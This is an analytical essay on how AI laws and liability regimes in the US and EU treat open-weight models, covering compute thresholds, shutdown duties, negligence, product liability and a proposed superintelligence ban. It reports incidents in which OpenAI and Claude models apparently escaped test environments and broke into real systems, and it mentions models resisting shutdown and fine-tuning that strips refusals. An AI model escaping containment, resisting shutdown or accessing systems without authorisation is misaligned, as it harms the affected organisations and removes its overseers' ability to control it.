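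The Commission can also order a provider to reduce a risk or to recall a model from the market, though a recall cannot remove copies people have already downloaded.

### Research before a model reaches the market

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", so a laboratory can train a model, test whether it can break into computers and then delete it without preparing any of the documents described above. The AI Act builds on European product-safety law, which governs goods that reach customers and mostly does not cover products still in development. A separate clause exempts models developed and used only for scientific research.

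The exclusion is less useful to projects that work in public. Some open projects post intermediate versions during training so that outsiders can study or criticise them. Uploading a model to a public site for the first time counts as placing it on the market, so such a project may lose the exclusion months before a company that keeps its prototypes private. It is not clear that calling the upload a research preview would prevent this.

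The largest companies cannot always avoid these duties by keeping a model internal. The European Commission regards a model as placed on the market if its developer uses it internally for processes essential to providing a product or service to others, or for processes that affect people's rights in the EU. A developer must also notify the Commission once it knows that training will pass 10^25 operations, which can be before training ends.

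### SB 1047 and the claim about jail

California came close to enacting a stricter law in 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February, and the legislature passed it in August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. The final text covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol before training a model and test the model before releasing it. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from an attack on critical infrastructure. Developers would have judged that risk themselves, and the state's Attorney General could have sued those who judged it badly.

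The developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". Open-source developers objected to the early drafts because they could not shut down copies on other people's computers. Amendments in mid-2024 narrowed the duty to training runs, models and modified copies that the developer controlled.

In the final text, a person who fine-tuned a covered model became its developer only by using at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. Otherwise, the original developer's duty of care extended to the modified copy. Meta, for example, would have had to consider what other people could do to a model at low cost before publishing it. Supporters thought this put the duty on the only party with the money to test. Opponents thought it made publishers responsible for what strangers did. Because the text required reasonable care rather than a guarantee of safety, the duty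 would probably have covered the removal of refusals, which is widely expected, but not a modification that no careful developer could have foreseen.

The Attorney General could seek up to 10% of the cost of the model's training computation for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. These penalties applied only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage, or theft, or had created an imminent threat to public safety. If the computation cost $140 million, the maximums were $14 million and $42 million.

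Opponents in the start-up world, including the investment firm Y Combinator, warned that the bill could send developers to jail for failing to foresee misuse. The warning had some basis in the early drafts, which required developers to certify to a new state agency, "under penalty of perjury", that they had complied with the safety rules. Perjury carries two to four years in prison in California, but it applies only to false statements, so a developer whose model hurt someone despite an honest certificate would not have committed perjury. However, California law treats a flat assertion that the speaker does not know to be true as a known falsehood, so a developer who certified a model's safety without checking could have been prosecuted.

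Wiener's August 2024 amendments removed the perjury clause and replaced the certificate with an ordinary statement of compliance, which left the bill with no criminal penalty of its own. The claim was therefore exaggerated in the spring and false by the time the legislature voted.

### What California and New York enacted

Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, on September 29, 2025, a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations but drops the shutdown duty and the ban on risky releases. Any developer above the threshold must publish a short report when it releases a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from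 these large developers.

SB 53 treats publishing a model's weights like any other release. It defines a developer more clearly than most texts do, covering only a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computation to pass the threshold. It therefore places no duties on a programmer who fine-tunes someone else's large model, or on a group that deliberately removes the model's refusals.

In 2026, open-source developers obtained changes concerning a different California law, the Digital Age Assurance Act of 2025, which requires operating system providers to ask for a user's age at account setup and pass an age range to applications. The act seemed to apply to volunteer-run versions of Linux, many of which have no central accounts, and perhaps to anyone who had contributed code. After open-source organisations complained, legislators wrote an exception into a follow-up bill, AB 1856.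 It says that an entity distributing software under a licence that allows people to "copy, redistribute, and modify" it is not an operating system provider. Slater reports that Colorado adopted a similar approach in its own age-check legislation.

This precedent is useful but limited. Companies that run accounts, such as Apple and Microsoft, can check ages instead without defeating the law's purpose. But often only the publisher could have tested a model for dangerous capabilities before it spread, so exempting everyone with an open licence could leave nobody to test it. Slater does not ask for an exemption from all regulation.

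The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computation for their largest models. It forbade them to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators rewrite it. The amended law drops the ban on releasing such models and follows SB 53 in most respects, including the $500 million revenue threshold. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and lowers the maximum fines to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

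### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. Parts of it closely resemble SB 53. Its base level of duties covers any "frontier developer", meaning an entity that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. These developers must publish a report on each new model by the time they release it and report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. This level has no revenue test, so a non-profit that trained such a model would have the same basic duties as Google.

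Two tiers above the base depend on revenue and AI spending over the previous three years:

| Tier | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Added duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Public risk plan, yearly outside audit, registration and a fee |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier, with a report at least every six months |

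A developer must meet both the revenue and the spending thresholds to enter a tier. A laboratory that had spent $5 billion but sold almost nothing would stay at the base level, even if its models were among the most capable in the world. Counting the revenue and spending of affiliated companies makes it harder for a developer to avoid a higher tier by releasing a model through a small subsidiary, but it does not affect an independent laboratory that has no sales yet.

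The count of 10^26 operations includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other substantial modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A company that trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then uses another 3 × 10^25 to improve its reasoning is therefore covered, because the total is 1.1 × 10^26. It is less clear whether a second company is covered if it downloads a model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations and adds 2 × 10^24 of its own. The finished model passes the threshold, but the second company supplied only about 2% of the computation. The FRONTIER Act covers an entity that has trained a frontier model "using" the required quantity, which probably means that the entity must have used that much itself. SB 53 makes this explicit, and Congress could copy its wording.

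Publishing weights is one of the bill's examples of a "substantial modification", a change in how a model is released that calls for an assessment of catastrophic risk. A company that had sold access to a model for six months would need a new public report no later than when it published the weights. A new check is sensible at that point because the company loses control of the model. But the report only has to describe the assessments that the developer made under its risk plan, and base-level developers don't need such a plan. A small developer could comply by describing the model's languages, uses and licence without testing whether it helps anyone make a weapon.

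Violating these duties can cost up to $1 million, and each day counts as a separate violation. A large developer that fails to register owes $10,000 a day.

The penalties are much harsher for defying an emergency order. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a developer's training, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order would last 90 days and be renewable. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation would be a crime with up to ten years in prison. The bill has no other prison term, so releasing a model without permission would not by itself lead to prison under the bill.

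An order also covers modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs. But it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who know of the order and act with them. A site that kept hosting the developer's official upload after receiving notice might be bound. A stranger who had already downloaded the model and was fine-tuning it alone would not be, even though the order would in theory cover the fine-tuned version. The Secretary might be able to name the stranger in a new order, but only if the stranger counted as a frontier developer, which is doubtful for the reason given above.

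The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them. Raising them would protect small developers as computing gets cheaper, but Congress would have to pass a new law to cover a dangerous model that falls below them. The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold.

The FRONTIER Act would replace most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because it would bar states from imposing their own duties on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Emergency orders would also become the only way for any federal official, including the President, to limit a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The administration could no longer use export controls for that purpose, as it arguably did with Fable 5 in June.

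### The AI Kill Switch Act and downloaded copies

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is a response to an accident with closed models. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment, reached the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face. Days later, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in the House. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) lists ControlAI and Americans for Responsible Innovation among the bill's supporters.

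A covered company would have to be able to stop its model from running, cut off users and shut the model down completely. If the Secretary of Homeland Security found that a serious incident had occurred, such as a model resisting shutdown, the Secretary could order the company to do any of these things. The maximum fine would be $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for failing to carry out an order. The Secretary would have to consider the company's degree of blame and its efforts to comply.

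A company is covered only if it operates a system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, offers that system to others "through a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism", and earns at least $500 million a year from it. Anyone who offers a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use is exempt.

Most open projects are therefore outside the bill. A non-profit that only posted weights for download would fail the revenue test, and probably also the test about how it offers the model, because unlike a hosted service, it does not run the model for anyone. The bill does not require a company to have trained the model, so a cloud provider that earned $500 million a year by running someone else's open-weight model would be covered. It could comply because the copies run on its own machines.

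A large company that both sells access to a model and publishes its weights would find the bill hard to comply with. Because it sells access, the bill requires it to be able to shut down "such technology", with no exception for copies that other people run. The company could stop its own service, delete its official download page and ask large hosts to remove their copies. It has no way to stop a copy on a private computer. It might ship the model with software that requests permission from a central server before each use, but a user who has the weights can run them with different software. It might train the model to stop working when it receives a secret phrase, but someone would have to type the phrase into every copy, and further training might erase the response.

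Read literally, the bill would make it unlawful for such a company to publish its best weights, though it does not explicitly ban this. A milder reading is possible because regulations would set the detailed duties, and the Secretary would have to consider how developers make the weights available when updating the definitions each year. Lieu's own argument also concerned closed models. In the August interview that his office published, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), he pointed to unauthorised hacking by "advanced closed-weight models". Congress could remove the doubt as California's legislators did in 2024, by limiting the duty to copies that the company controls, but the Secretary would still be unable to stop a dangerous model after its publication.

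### Dangerous models from small groups

Newsom raised a version of the main objection to basing duties on size when he vetoed SB 1047. He warned that smaller, specialised models might be at least as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered, and that a law aimed at size could give the public a false sense of security. Open weights strengthen this objection, because a group with a $5 million budget could not afford to train a model using 10^26 operations but could download one, train it further on virus research and publish the result.

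Such a group would have no duties under SB 53 because it did not use enough computation itself. Its revenue would fall below the threshold in both state laws and would be too low for the AI Kill Switch Act to apply. It would probably not be covered by the base level of the FRONTIER Act, and in Europe its computation would be far below one third of that used to train the original model.

Defenders of size tests can answer that most of the danger comes from the original model. If the original developer tests its model before publication as an attacker would, by removing the refusals and training it further on some dangerous material, it measures most of what a small group could achieve by modifying it. SB 1047 took this approach by extending the developer's duty of care to cheap modifications. The European guidelines imply a similar approach, since they shift the duty to a modifier only when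 the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen the change in risk.

Relying on the original developer to test how its model could be fine-tuned works when that developer is subject to the law and tests well. It fails if that developer ignores the law, or if a small group adds knowledge that the testers did not think to try. The original developer also tests only against the fine-tuning methods that exist at the time, while its weights stay available as those methods improve.

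A rule based on capability could cover developers of any size, including small groups. The European Commission's power to designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk comes closest to such a rule. But the Commission must first learn what the model can do, and for an open model it may learn this only after thousands of people have downloaded it. To find out earlier, it would have to require small groups to test their models, which would impose the burden that size thresholds are meant to avoid.

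A narrower duty would avoid most of that burden. It could require only people who deliberately train a capable model on hazardous material, such as data on making viruses more transmissible, to have the model tested before they publish it, whatever their revenue. This would follow Slater's principle, because someone who chooses such data knows what the model is learning. The programmer who fine-tunes a model on legal summaries could publish it without testing, even if the fine-tuning had accidentally removed its refusals.

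## Liability for harm after an open release

Lawmakers could instead let anyone publish a model without a test and make those responsible pay for any harm that follows. This approach needs no compute threshold or testing office, and a project whose model hurts nobody would pay for little beyond legal advice and insurance. Victims would bring the claims themselves, whereas under California's SB 1047 a state official would have done so. But people who favour liability disagree about who should pay. Other people or companies may have modified the model, hosted it and built it into a product before someone used it to do harm, and each can blame someone else.

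Senator Hawley, who sponsors the testing bill S. 2938, would let victims sue the developer. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, he compares AI to a defective toy car that injures a child, whose parents can sue the maker. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes nearly the opposite. Developers that joined a private oversight scheme would be immune from tort suits over users' misuse (a tort is a wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the victim can sue). They would still have to obey civil rights, consumer protection and other statutes, and would be liable for their own use of a model, for instance if it escaped from their servers and harmed someone.

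### Responsibility and control

In an essay on dri.es, Buytaert proposes that each party be responsible for what it controls. A developer controls the training, the testing and the decision to release. A download site controls what it displays about a file's origin and which security checks it runs. A company that builds a product controls which data and tools the model can reach and which actions need a person's approval. Users control whether they deliberately misuse the model. In his example, the owner of a fraudulent site that runs on his Drupal software is responsible for the fraud. The Drupal project is responsible for tasks such as fixing reported security flaws and telling site owners to upgrade.

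The comparison suits web software better than model weights. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) point out in *Open-Access AI* that outsiders cannot properly repair a flaw that comes from a model's training data or architecture, because they have only the weights. They can add safeguards or ask the developer for a better model. By Buytaert's principle, the developer of an open-weight model should therefore carry more responsibility for the model's flaws than the Drupal project does for Drupal's.

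Liability is harder to settle because a company that publishes its model's weights chooses to give up control over their use. Suppose the police tell two companies that criminals are using their models for fraud. The company with a closed model can shut the criminals' accounts, and a court might well find it careless if it did nothing. The company that published its weights cannot stop them. If liability depended only on present control, that company would owe the victims nothing, even though it gave up control by choice.

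Buytaert avoids part of this problem by holding developers responsible for the decision to release, but a court would still have to decide whether they must also pay for what strangers do later. He also uses the example of a bar, which in many American states can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who then hurts someone. A bar can see its customer, whereas a developer who releases a model to everyone cannot see who uses it. Defenders can treat this as a reason to excuse the developer, and critics can treat it as the main problem with open release. It seems fairest to judge developers by what they knew, or could have found out, on the day they published, which is roughly what negligence law does.

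### Negligence

To win a negligence case, a victim has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused a kind of damage that the law compensates.

Courts often find no duty to protect strangers from other people's crimes. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that developers may owe a duty to members of the public who use or interact with their products. A hospital that suffers a network attack has done neither, so a court would have to extend the duty further to cover it. American courts also tend to reject negligence claims between strangers when the victim lost only money, which is a serious obstacle for victims of fraud.

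One common test of carelessness compares the burden of a precaution with the harm it would probably prevent. Suppose a test before release costs $300,000, an untested release has a 1% chance of causing $100 million in damage, and the test would halve that chance:

0.5% × $100 million = $500,000

The test prevents more expected damage than it costs, so skipping it would be careless. Showing that publishing at all was careless is much harder under the same formula, because the burden of not publishing includes everything lawful users would have done with the model. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* notes that scholars debate this formula, and that courts would probably hold developers to the standard of experts. Attacking one's own model to find its weaknesses, analysing risks and hiring outside auditors are becoming normal in the industry, so a developer who skips them will find it harder to claim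 that it took reasonable care.

The victim must prove that the harm would not have happened without this model. The releaser has no record of how people use copies on their own computers, and it is rarely possible to tell from a threatening letter which model wrote it. Even if the police find the model on the criminal's laptop, the releaser can argue that other free models would have written the same letter. That defence is strong if the model has ordinary abilities, but weak if it was the first open model that could do something dangerous. The victim also has to show that more care would have prevented the harm. If the releaser skipped a test but would have published the same weights after seeing the results, skipping the test did not cause the harm.

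Finally, the harm must be a foreseeable result of the carelessness. *Acting with AI* (2026) observes that a developer cannot predict which false statement a language model will produce in reply to a new input. Some scholars answer that developers can still foresee the general kind of failure, and that courts should ask about that instead. *Acting with AI* accepts that this helps establish a duty but doubts that courts can use it to divide the blame among several people.

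A releaser would probably argue that a criminal's deliberate act broke the chain of causation. But *Operational Agency* (2026) cites the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, for the rule that a later act does not break the chain if it falls within the risk the defendant created. The paper accepts that a user's malicious prompt may become the legal cause of the harm, but says the developer may still share liability for making a tool so easy to exploit. A releaser would struggle to argue that the removal of safeguards was unforeseeable, but could more plausibly argue that an unusual crime was.

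*The AI Criminal Mastermind* argues that a developer who blames a user for bypassing the safeguards would have to prove who the user was and that the bypass happened, and possibly that the safeguards were adequate. A company with a closed model can look for evidence of the user's identity and the bypass in its records, but a developer who released a model openly has no such records.

### Product liability in the United States

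Under strict product liability in the United States, a manufacturer can be liable without proof of carelessness, but the victim must show that the product was defective. States set most of these rules, and their courts disagree on whether software is a product. Strict liability generally covers only those in the business of supplying such products. It probably would not cover a volunteer group, but it might cover a company that gives away model weights to attract customers to its cloud service.

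In many states, a victim who claims the design was defective must describe a reasonable alternative that would have prevented the harm. For published weights, the alternative must still work after fine-tuning. Better refusal training would not, since Nobel and colleagues put the cost of removing such safeguards at under $200. Leaving material on making viruses more dangerous out of the training data might qualify, if the developer could do so without ruining the model for other work. It is hard to think of a comparable design against fraud, because the ability to write a convincing letter has both honest and fraudulent uses.

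### The European Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it through the cloud. It replaces a 1985 law and covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. The manufacturer must pay for harm that a defect causes, even if it took every care.

Member states must write the Directive into national law. By June 2026, only Hungary had done so and ten others had published drafts, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), dated December 4, reports that Ireland had not yet published a draft, though its government expected to meet the deadline.

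The Directive does not mention model weights. Its introductory recitals classify providers of AI systems as manufacturers, but "the mere source code of software" as information, which is not a product. Someone who releases weights could argue that they resemble source code because they do nothing until other software runs them. A victim could answer that the weights determine how the finished system behaves and are therefore a component of it. The victim's argument seems stronger once someone has built the model into a working product.

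The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Uploading the software to an open repository does not change this, and non-profits normally qualify. Charging a price ends the exclusion, and so does taking users' personal data in exchange, unless the data is used only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. A company can act commercially while charging nothing, so a business like Meta could not rely on the exclusion just because its weights are free. The recitals also describe open-source software as having openly shared source code and a licence that lets anyone use and change it. The exclusion may therefore not cover a non-profit that publishes weights but not its code, or that forbids some uses.

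A company that builds software excluded from the Directive into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects. If a medication app uses a volunteer group's model and the model wrongly tells a patient to double a dose, the patient can claim from the app's maker but not, under the Directive, from the volunteers. This gives the company a reason to test the model first. If the model's developer had supplied it commercially, the patient could claim the whole sum from either business. The app's maker may agree not to seek reimbursement from a small software supplier, but that agreement cannot reduce what the patient is owed.

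The Directive also makes defects easier to prove. Courts can order a manufacturer to hand over evidence and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim of an AI system does not have to explain how the system works and only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely.

If a product is defective, a third party's act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. For example, a company whose software has an unacceptable security hole is liable even if a hacker exploited the hole to cause the harm. But a criminal's use of a model does not in itself make the model defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect in reasonably foreseeable use. Such use includes some misuse, but the examples in the recitals are misuse by inattentive machine operators and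 by children.

Under the Directive, a manufacturer can escape liability for a defect that arose after the product reached the market, unless the defect came from something within its control, such as its own software updates. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially becomes the manufacturer of the modified version. However, the Directive's definition of control includes modifications the manufacturer "authorises or consents to", and an open licence permits everyone to modify the model. If a court treated the licence as consent, a commercial releaser could be liable for changes made by strangers. The narrower reading, that the licence is not consent, is more convincing because otherwise the rule on independent modifiers would hardly ever apply to open software, but the text does not rule out the broader one.

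The Directive compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for work. A patient injured because a defective system failed could seek compensation under it, but a hospital could not use it to recover the cost of a break-in. It does not cover money lost to fraud.

A second law, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped with such losses. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to make it easier to prove that someone's fault had led an AI system to cause harm, but formally withdrew it in the second half of 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, 2026). Each country's own law therefore still governs claims based on fault. Britain may follow the European Union on product liability. The Law Commission proposed strict liability for software and AI in October 2026 and expects to finish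 its report in late 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026).

### The AI LEAD and RISE Acts

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), S. 2937, would create a federal right to sue over harm from AI. Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced it on the same day as S. 2938. Its definition of an AI system is very broad and has no compute threshold. Its definition of a developer, much like the one in S. 2938, includes anyone who substantially modifies a system, even for personal use. The bill makes no exception for volunteers or open models. The sponsors presented it mainly as protection for children who use chatbots, but as written it would also cover a student who publishes a small fine-tuned model.

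Under the bill, a victim could sue a developer over careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about the product. Developers would also be strictly liable for a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous when someone "used or misused" it in a foreseeable way. A claim about design would usually require proof that a reasonable alternative design existed. The bill's definition of "harm" includes financial injury, so unlike the European Directive, it could help victims of fraud.

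The developer would not be strictly liable for harm caused solely by a "substantial modification", which must be a change that the developer neither authorised nor could reasonably have expected. An open licence authorises changes in general, and every releaser knows that someone will remove the model's refusals. The bill thus gives closed developers a defence that releasers could seldom use. The definition might even protect the person who removed the refusals, since a deployer (someone who uses or operates the system) becomes liable as a developer for a modification only if it meets the same definition.

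Under the bill, a deployer may be liable in the developer's place when a court cannot reach the developer or the developer is insolvent. An American company running a Chinese model could therefore have to pay for defects in a model it did not train and cannot properly repair. This would give such companies a strong reason to choose models whose developers are rich and within reach of American courts, which would favour the largest closed providers over small open projects.

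Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the *RISE Act of 2025* (2025), which would protect developers from claims over an AI product's errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client. To qualify, a developer would have to publish the instructions that shape the model's behaviour and a model card describing its training data, tests and limitations. It would have 30 days to update these documents after finding a serious new failure. Reckless developers would get no protection. Her office's *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) stresses that the professional would remain responsible for the advice.

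The bill treats open and closed models alike. A releaser could easily meet the duty to update, since it would only have to correct a web page, not every copy of the model. Someone who fine-tunes another developer's model might be unable to describe the original training data and so might lose the immunity. The immunity would not apply when a criminal misused the model, because no professional would be serving a client.

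Neither bill had moved beyond introduction by August 3, 2026, according to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026).

### What a licence can disclaim

Common open-source licences offer the work "as is" and disclaim liability for damage. This disclaimer can protect a releaser from claims by a business that downloaded the model and lost money relying on it, but not from claims by crime victims, who never accepted the licence. Under the European Directive, contract terms also cannot limit a manufacturer's liability to an injured person, and the AI LEAD Act would make terms that waive victims' rights unenforceable.

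A releaser might also require whoever modifies the model to reimburse it for claims. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) mentions such indemnity clauses as one way for the parties to divide the risk. These clauses protect the releaser only up to the amount the modifier can pay, and not at all if the modifier is anonymous.

Rules about use are weak for other reasons. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Only 106 had a policy on acceptable use, and about 61% used permissive open-source licences. Licences such as Apache 2.0 grant such broad rights that they leave almost no room for a separate ban on harmful uses. American courts are sceptical of terms that a website merely links to, and a releaser usually cannot see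 who is breaking them. Copyright may not protect weights, in which case people might not need the licence to copy them.

A releaser's ban on fraud could still affect a lawsuit. Under the AI LEAD Act, the ban would help show that fraud was not an intended use, but a victim could cite it as evidence that the releaser foresaw fraud.

### One fraud and four possible defendants

Suppose an American company publishes a general-purpose model free of charge. A modifier using a pseudonym strips out the refusals and uploads an "uncensored" version, which a host runs for paying customers. One customer uses it to write messages that appear to come from a widow's bank, and she sends him $40,000. Under ordinary American law, her claims would look roughly like this:

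| Defendant | What she must show | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| User | He knowingly lied, and she lost money because she believed him | Finding him, and finding the money |
| Host | It knew or should have known of the fraud and failed to act with reasonable care | Doubtful duty to a stranger; a loss of money only; possible legal immunity for online services |
| Modifier | A careful person would not have published the stripped model, and the fraud would then have failed | The pseudonym; other available models; the user's own crime |
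| Releaser | A careful company would have released the model differently, and the fraud would then have failed | The same alternatives; two later deliberate acts; a loss of money only |

The user is the easiest party to hold responsible but probably the hardest to collect damages from. The victim's claim against the host depends largely on the host's records. If other victims had complained about the same account and the host had ignored them, she could argue that the host knew what the user was doing and could have stopped him. A site that only stored the file would have seen the download but not the messages.

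The modifier acted deliberately, and advertising the missing refusals would be evidence that misuse was foreseeable. The releaser's position is much better. Refusals would not have stopped a thief who described the messages as a bank's ordinary notices, so probably no safeguard would have made a difference.

The AI LEAD Act would let the victim sue even though she lost only money. Since nobody can find the person who modified the model, she could also ask the court to hold the host liable in his place, but she would still have to prove that a defect or careless design caused her loss. If she lived in France, the European Directive would not cover her loss, and she would have to rely on French law.

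The releaser would face a greater risk of liability if its model had been the first to give reliable help with a deadly virus, and an attacker had used that help. No substitute would have been available, and a test might have persuaded a careful developer not to publish. But the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for harm on that scale, because nobody can pay for it. Suppose the releaser is a non-profit with $5 million in assets and insurance, and its model has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion in damage. The expected damage is $10 million, but the non-profit's expected payment is 1% × $5 million = $50,000. A $300,000 test that removed the risk would save the public far more than it cost, but a releaser considering only its own finances would skip it. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap only up to the limit of the policy.

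## Making development itself an offence

Testing rules and lawsuits take effect mainly when a developer releases a model or when a model harms someone. Some lawmakers and AI researchers think this is too late for the most capable systems and want to make building them a crime. On September 23, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate). The bill would forbid anyone to develop, possess or fund certain AI systems, even if they never release them. Superintelligence usually means AI that surpasses people at nearly every kind of thinking, but the bill has its own definition and also covers less capable systems. It remains in committee, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in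 early January 2027, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### Danger inside the laboratory

Even if a company never releases a model, a thief who copies the file containing its weights can run the model, remove its refusals and pass it on. The result is much like an open release, but a penalty for release would not apply to the company.

A model can also do harm while its developer is testing it. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes three incidents in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments run by outside companies and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models and the accident with Meta's Muse Spark also happened during tests. A law that only required more testing before release would not have prevented these incidents, and might cause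 more of them unless it also set standards for secure test environments.

The third danger is internal use. In November METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research and development, according to an article in Reason. If each model helps to build the next, a company's private models could become far more capable than any model an inspector has seen. S. 2938 forbids deploying an untested model outside the developer's custody, so a company that used its best model only internally would not break that ban.

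One argument for prison rather than fines is that a company expecting to win an enormously valuable technology might be willing to pay a fine, but its chief executive would have to serve a prison sentence personally.

These dangers justify some rule before release, but not necessarily making development a crime. Congress could require protection against theft, isolated test environments and reports on internal use. The emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act would already cover training and internal use. The case for a ban also depends on the claim that nobody knows how to keep a superintelligent system safe, even in a well-run laboratory. If that is right, security rules would only delay the loss of control.

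The argument also applies less to open projects than to companies with closed models. Theft matters little to a developer who plans to publish the weights anyway, and a compulsory test before publication would examine the model before copies spread. An open project would be as dangerous as a closed laboratory only if its model escaped during training or its members used the model privately for a long time, and few volunteer groups have enough computers for that kind of private use.

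### Supporters in the companies and in Britain

Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, and the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) names two of them. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence could turn out extremely well or extremely badly and objects to taking that gamble. Google DeepMind software engineer Swante Scholz, speaking only for himself, thinks the present course will most likely end in an existential catastrophe. They know how the laboratories work, but the endorsements are too few to show what most of their colleagues think. Neither statement addresses open models or the possession of weights.

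In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI, which also backs the AI Kill Switch Act, argued for a ban before Sanders did. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by its director, Andrea Miotti, and colleagues, proposed a 20-year ban on superintelligence. It would also ban systems that can break out of their environment and systems that improve other AI at machine speed. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed a ControlAI statement that described superintelligent systems as a threat to national and global security. The statement called only for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, so it does not show that those politicians want a new criminal offence.

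*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, also cites commitments by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause development if a model became too dangerous for their safeguards, and describes the bill as holding them to their word. Those commitments would let a company keep developing a dangerous model if it had adequate safeguards, whereas S. 5493 would forbid some abilities regardless of safeguards. This stricter approach suits open-weight models better than closed ones, because people who download a model can remove its safeguards.

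Some groups that share the sponsors' concern about superintelligence do not support the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that the sponsors deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously but that a "more measured approach" was necessary (Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026)). President Trump, who opposes the idea of a ban, told the United Nations the day before the bill's introduction, "We will only encourage superintelligence" (Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*).

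### How the definition changed

Sanders and Casar announced the bill on September 3 and narrowed its central definition before introducing it almost three weeks later. The original definition appears in their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The narrower one appears in their September 23 press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted in *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

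| | September 3 | September 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with people | Abilities that "match or exceed" human ones | Abilities that exceed human ones |
| Range | "A broad range of domains or tasks" | "Most domains" |
| Later changes | Includes a system that someone could "easily" modify to qualify | Not mentioned |
| Alternative test | Able to disempower humanity, including by overthrowing or "undermining" the government | Able to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the government |

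The word "match" would have caused trouble immediately. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released its Astra model, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). That term usually means AI with roughly human ability across many kinds of work. A prosecutor could have quoted Brockman as evidence that OpenAI had already built an illegal system.

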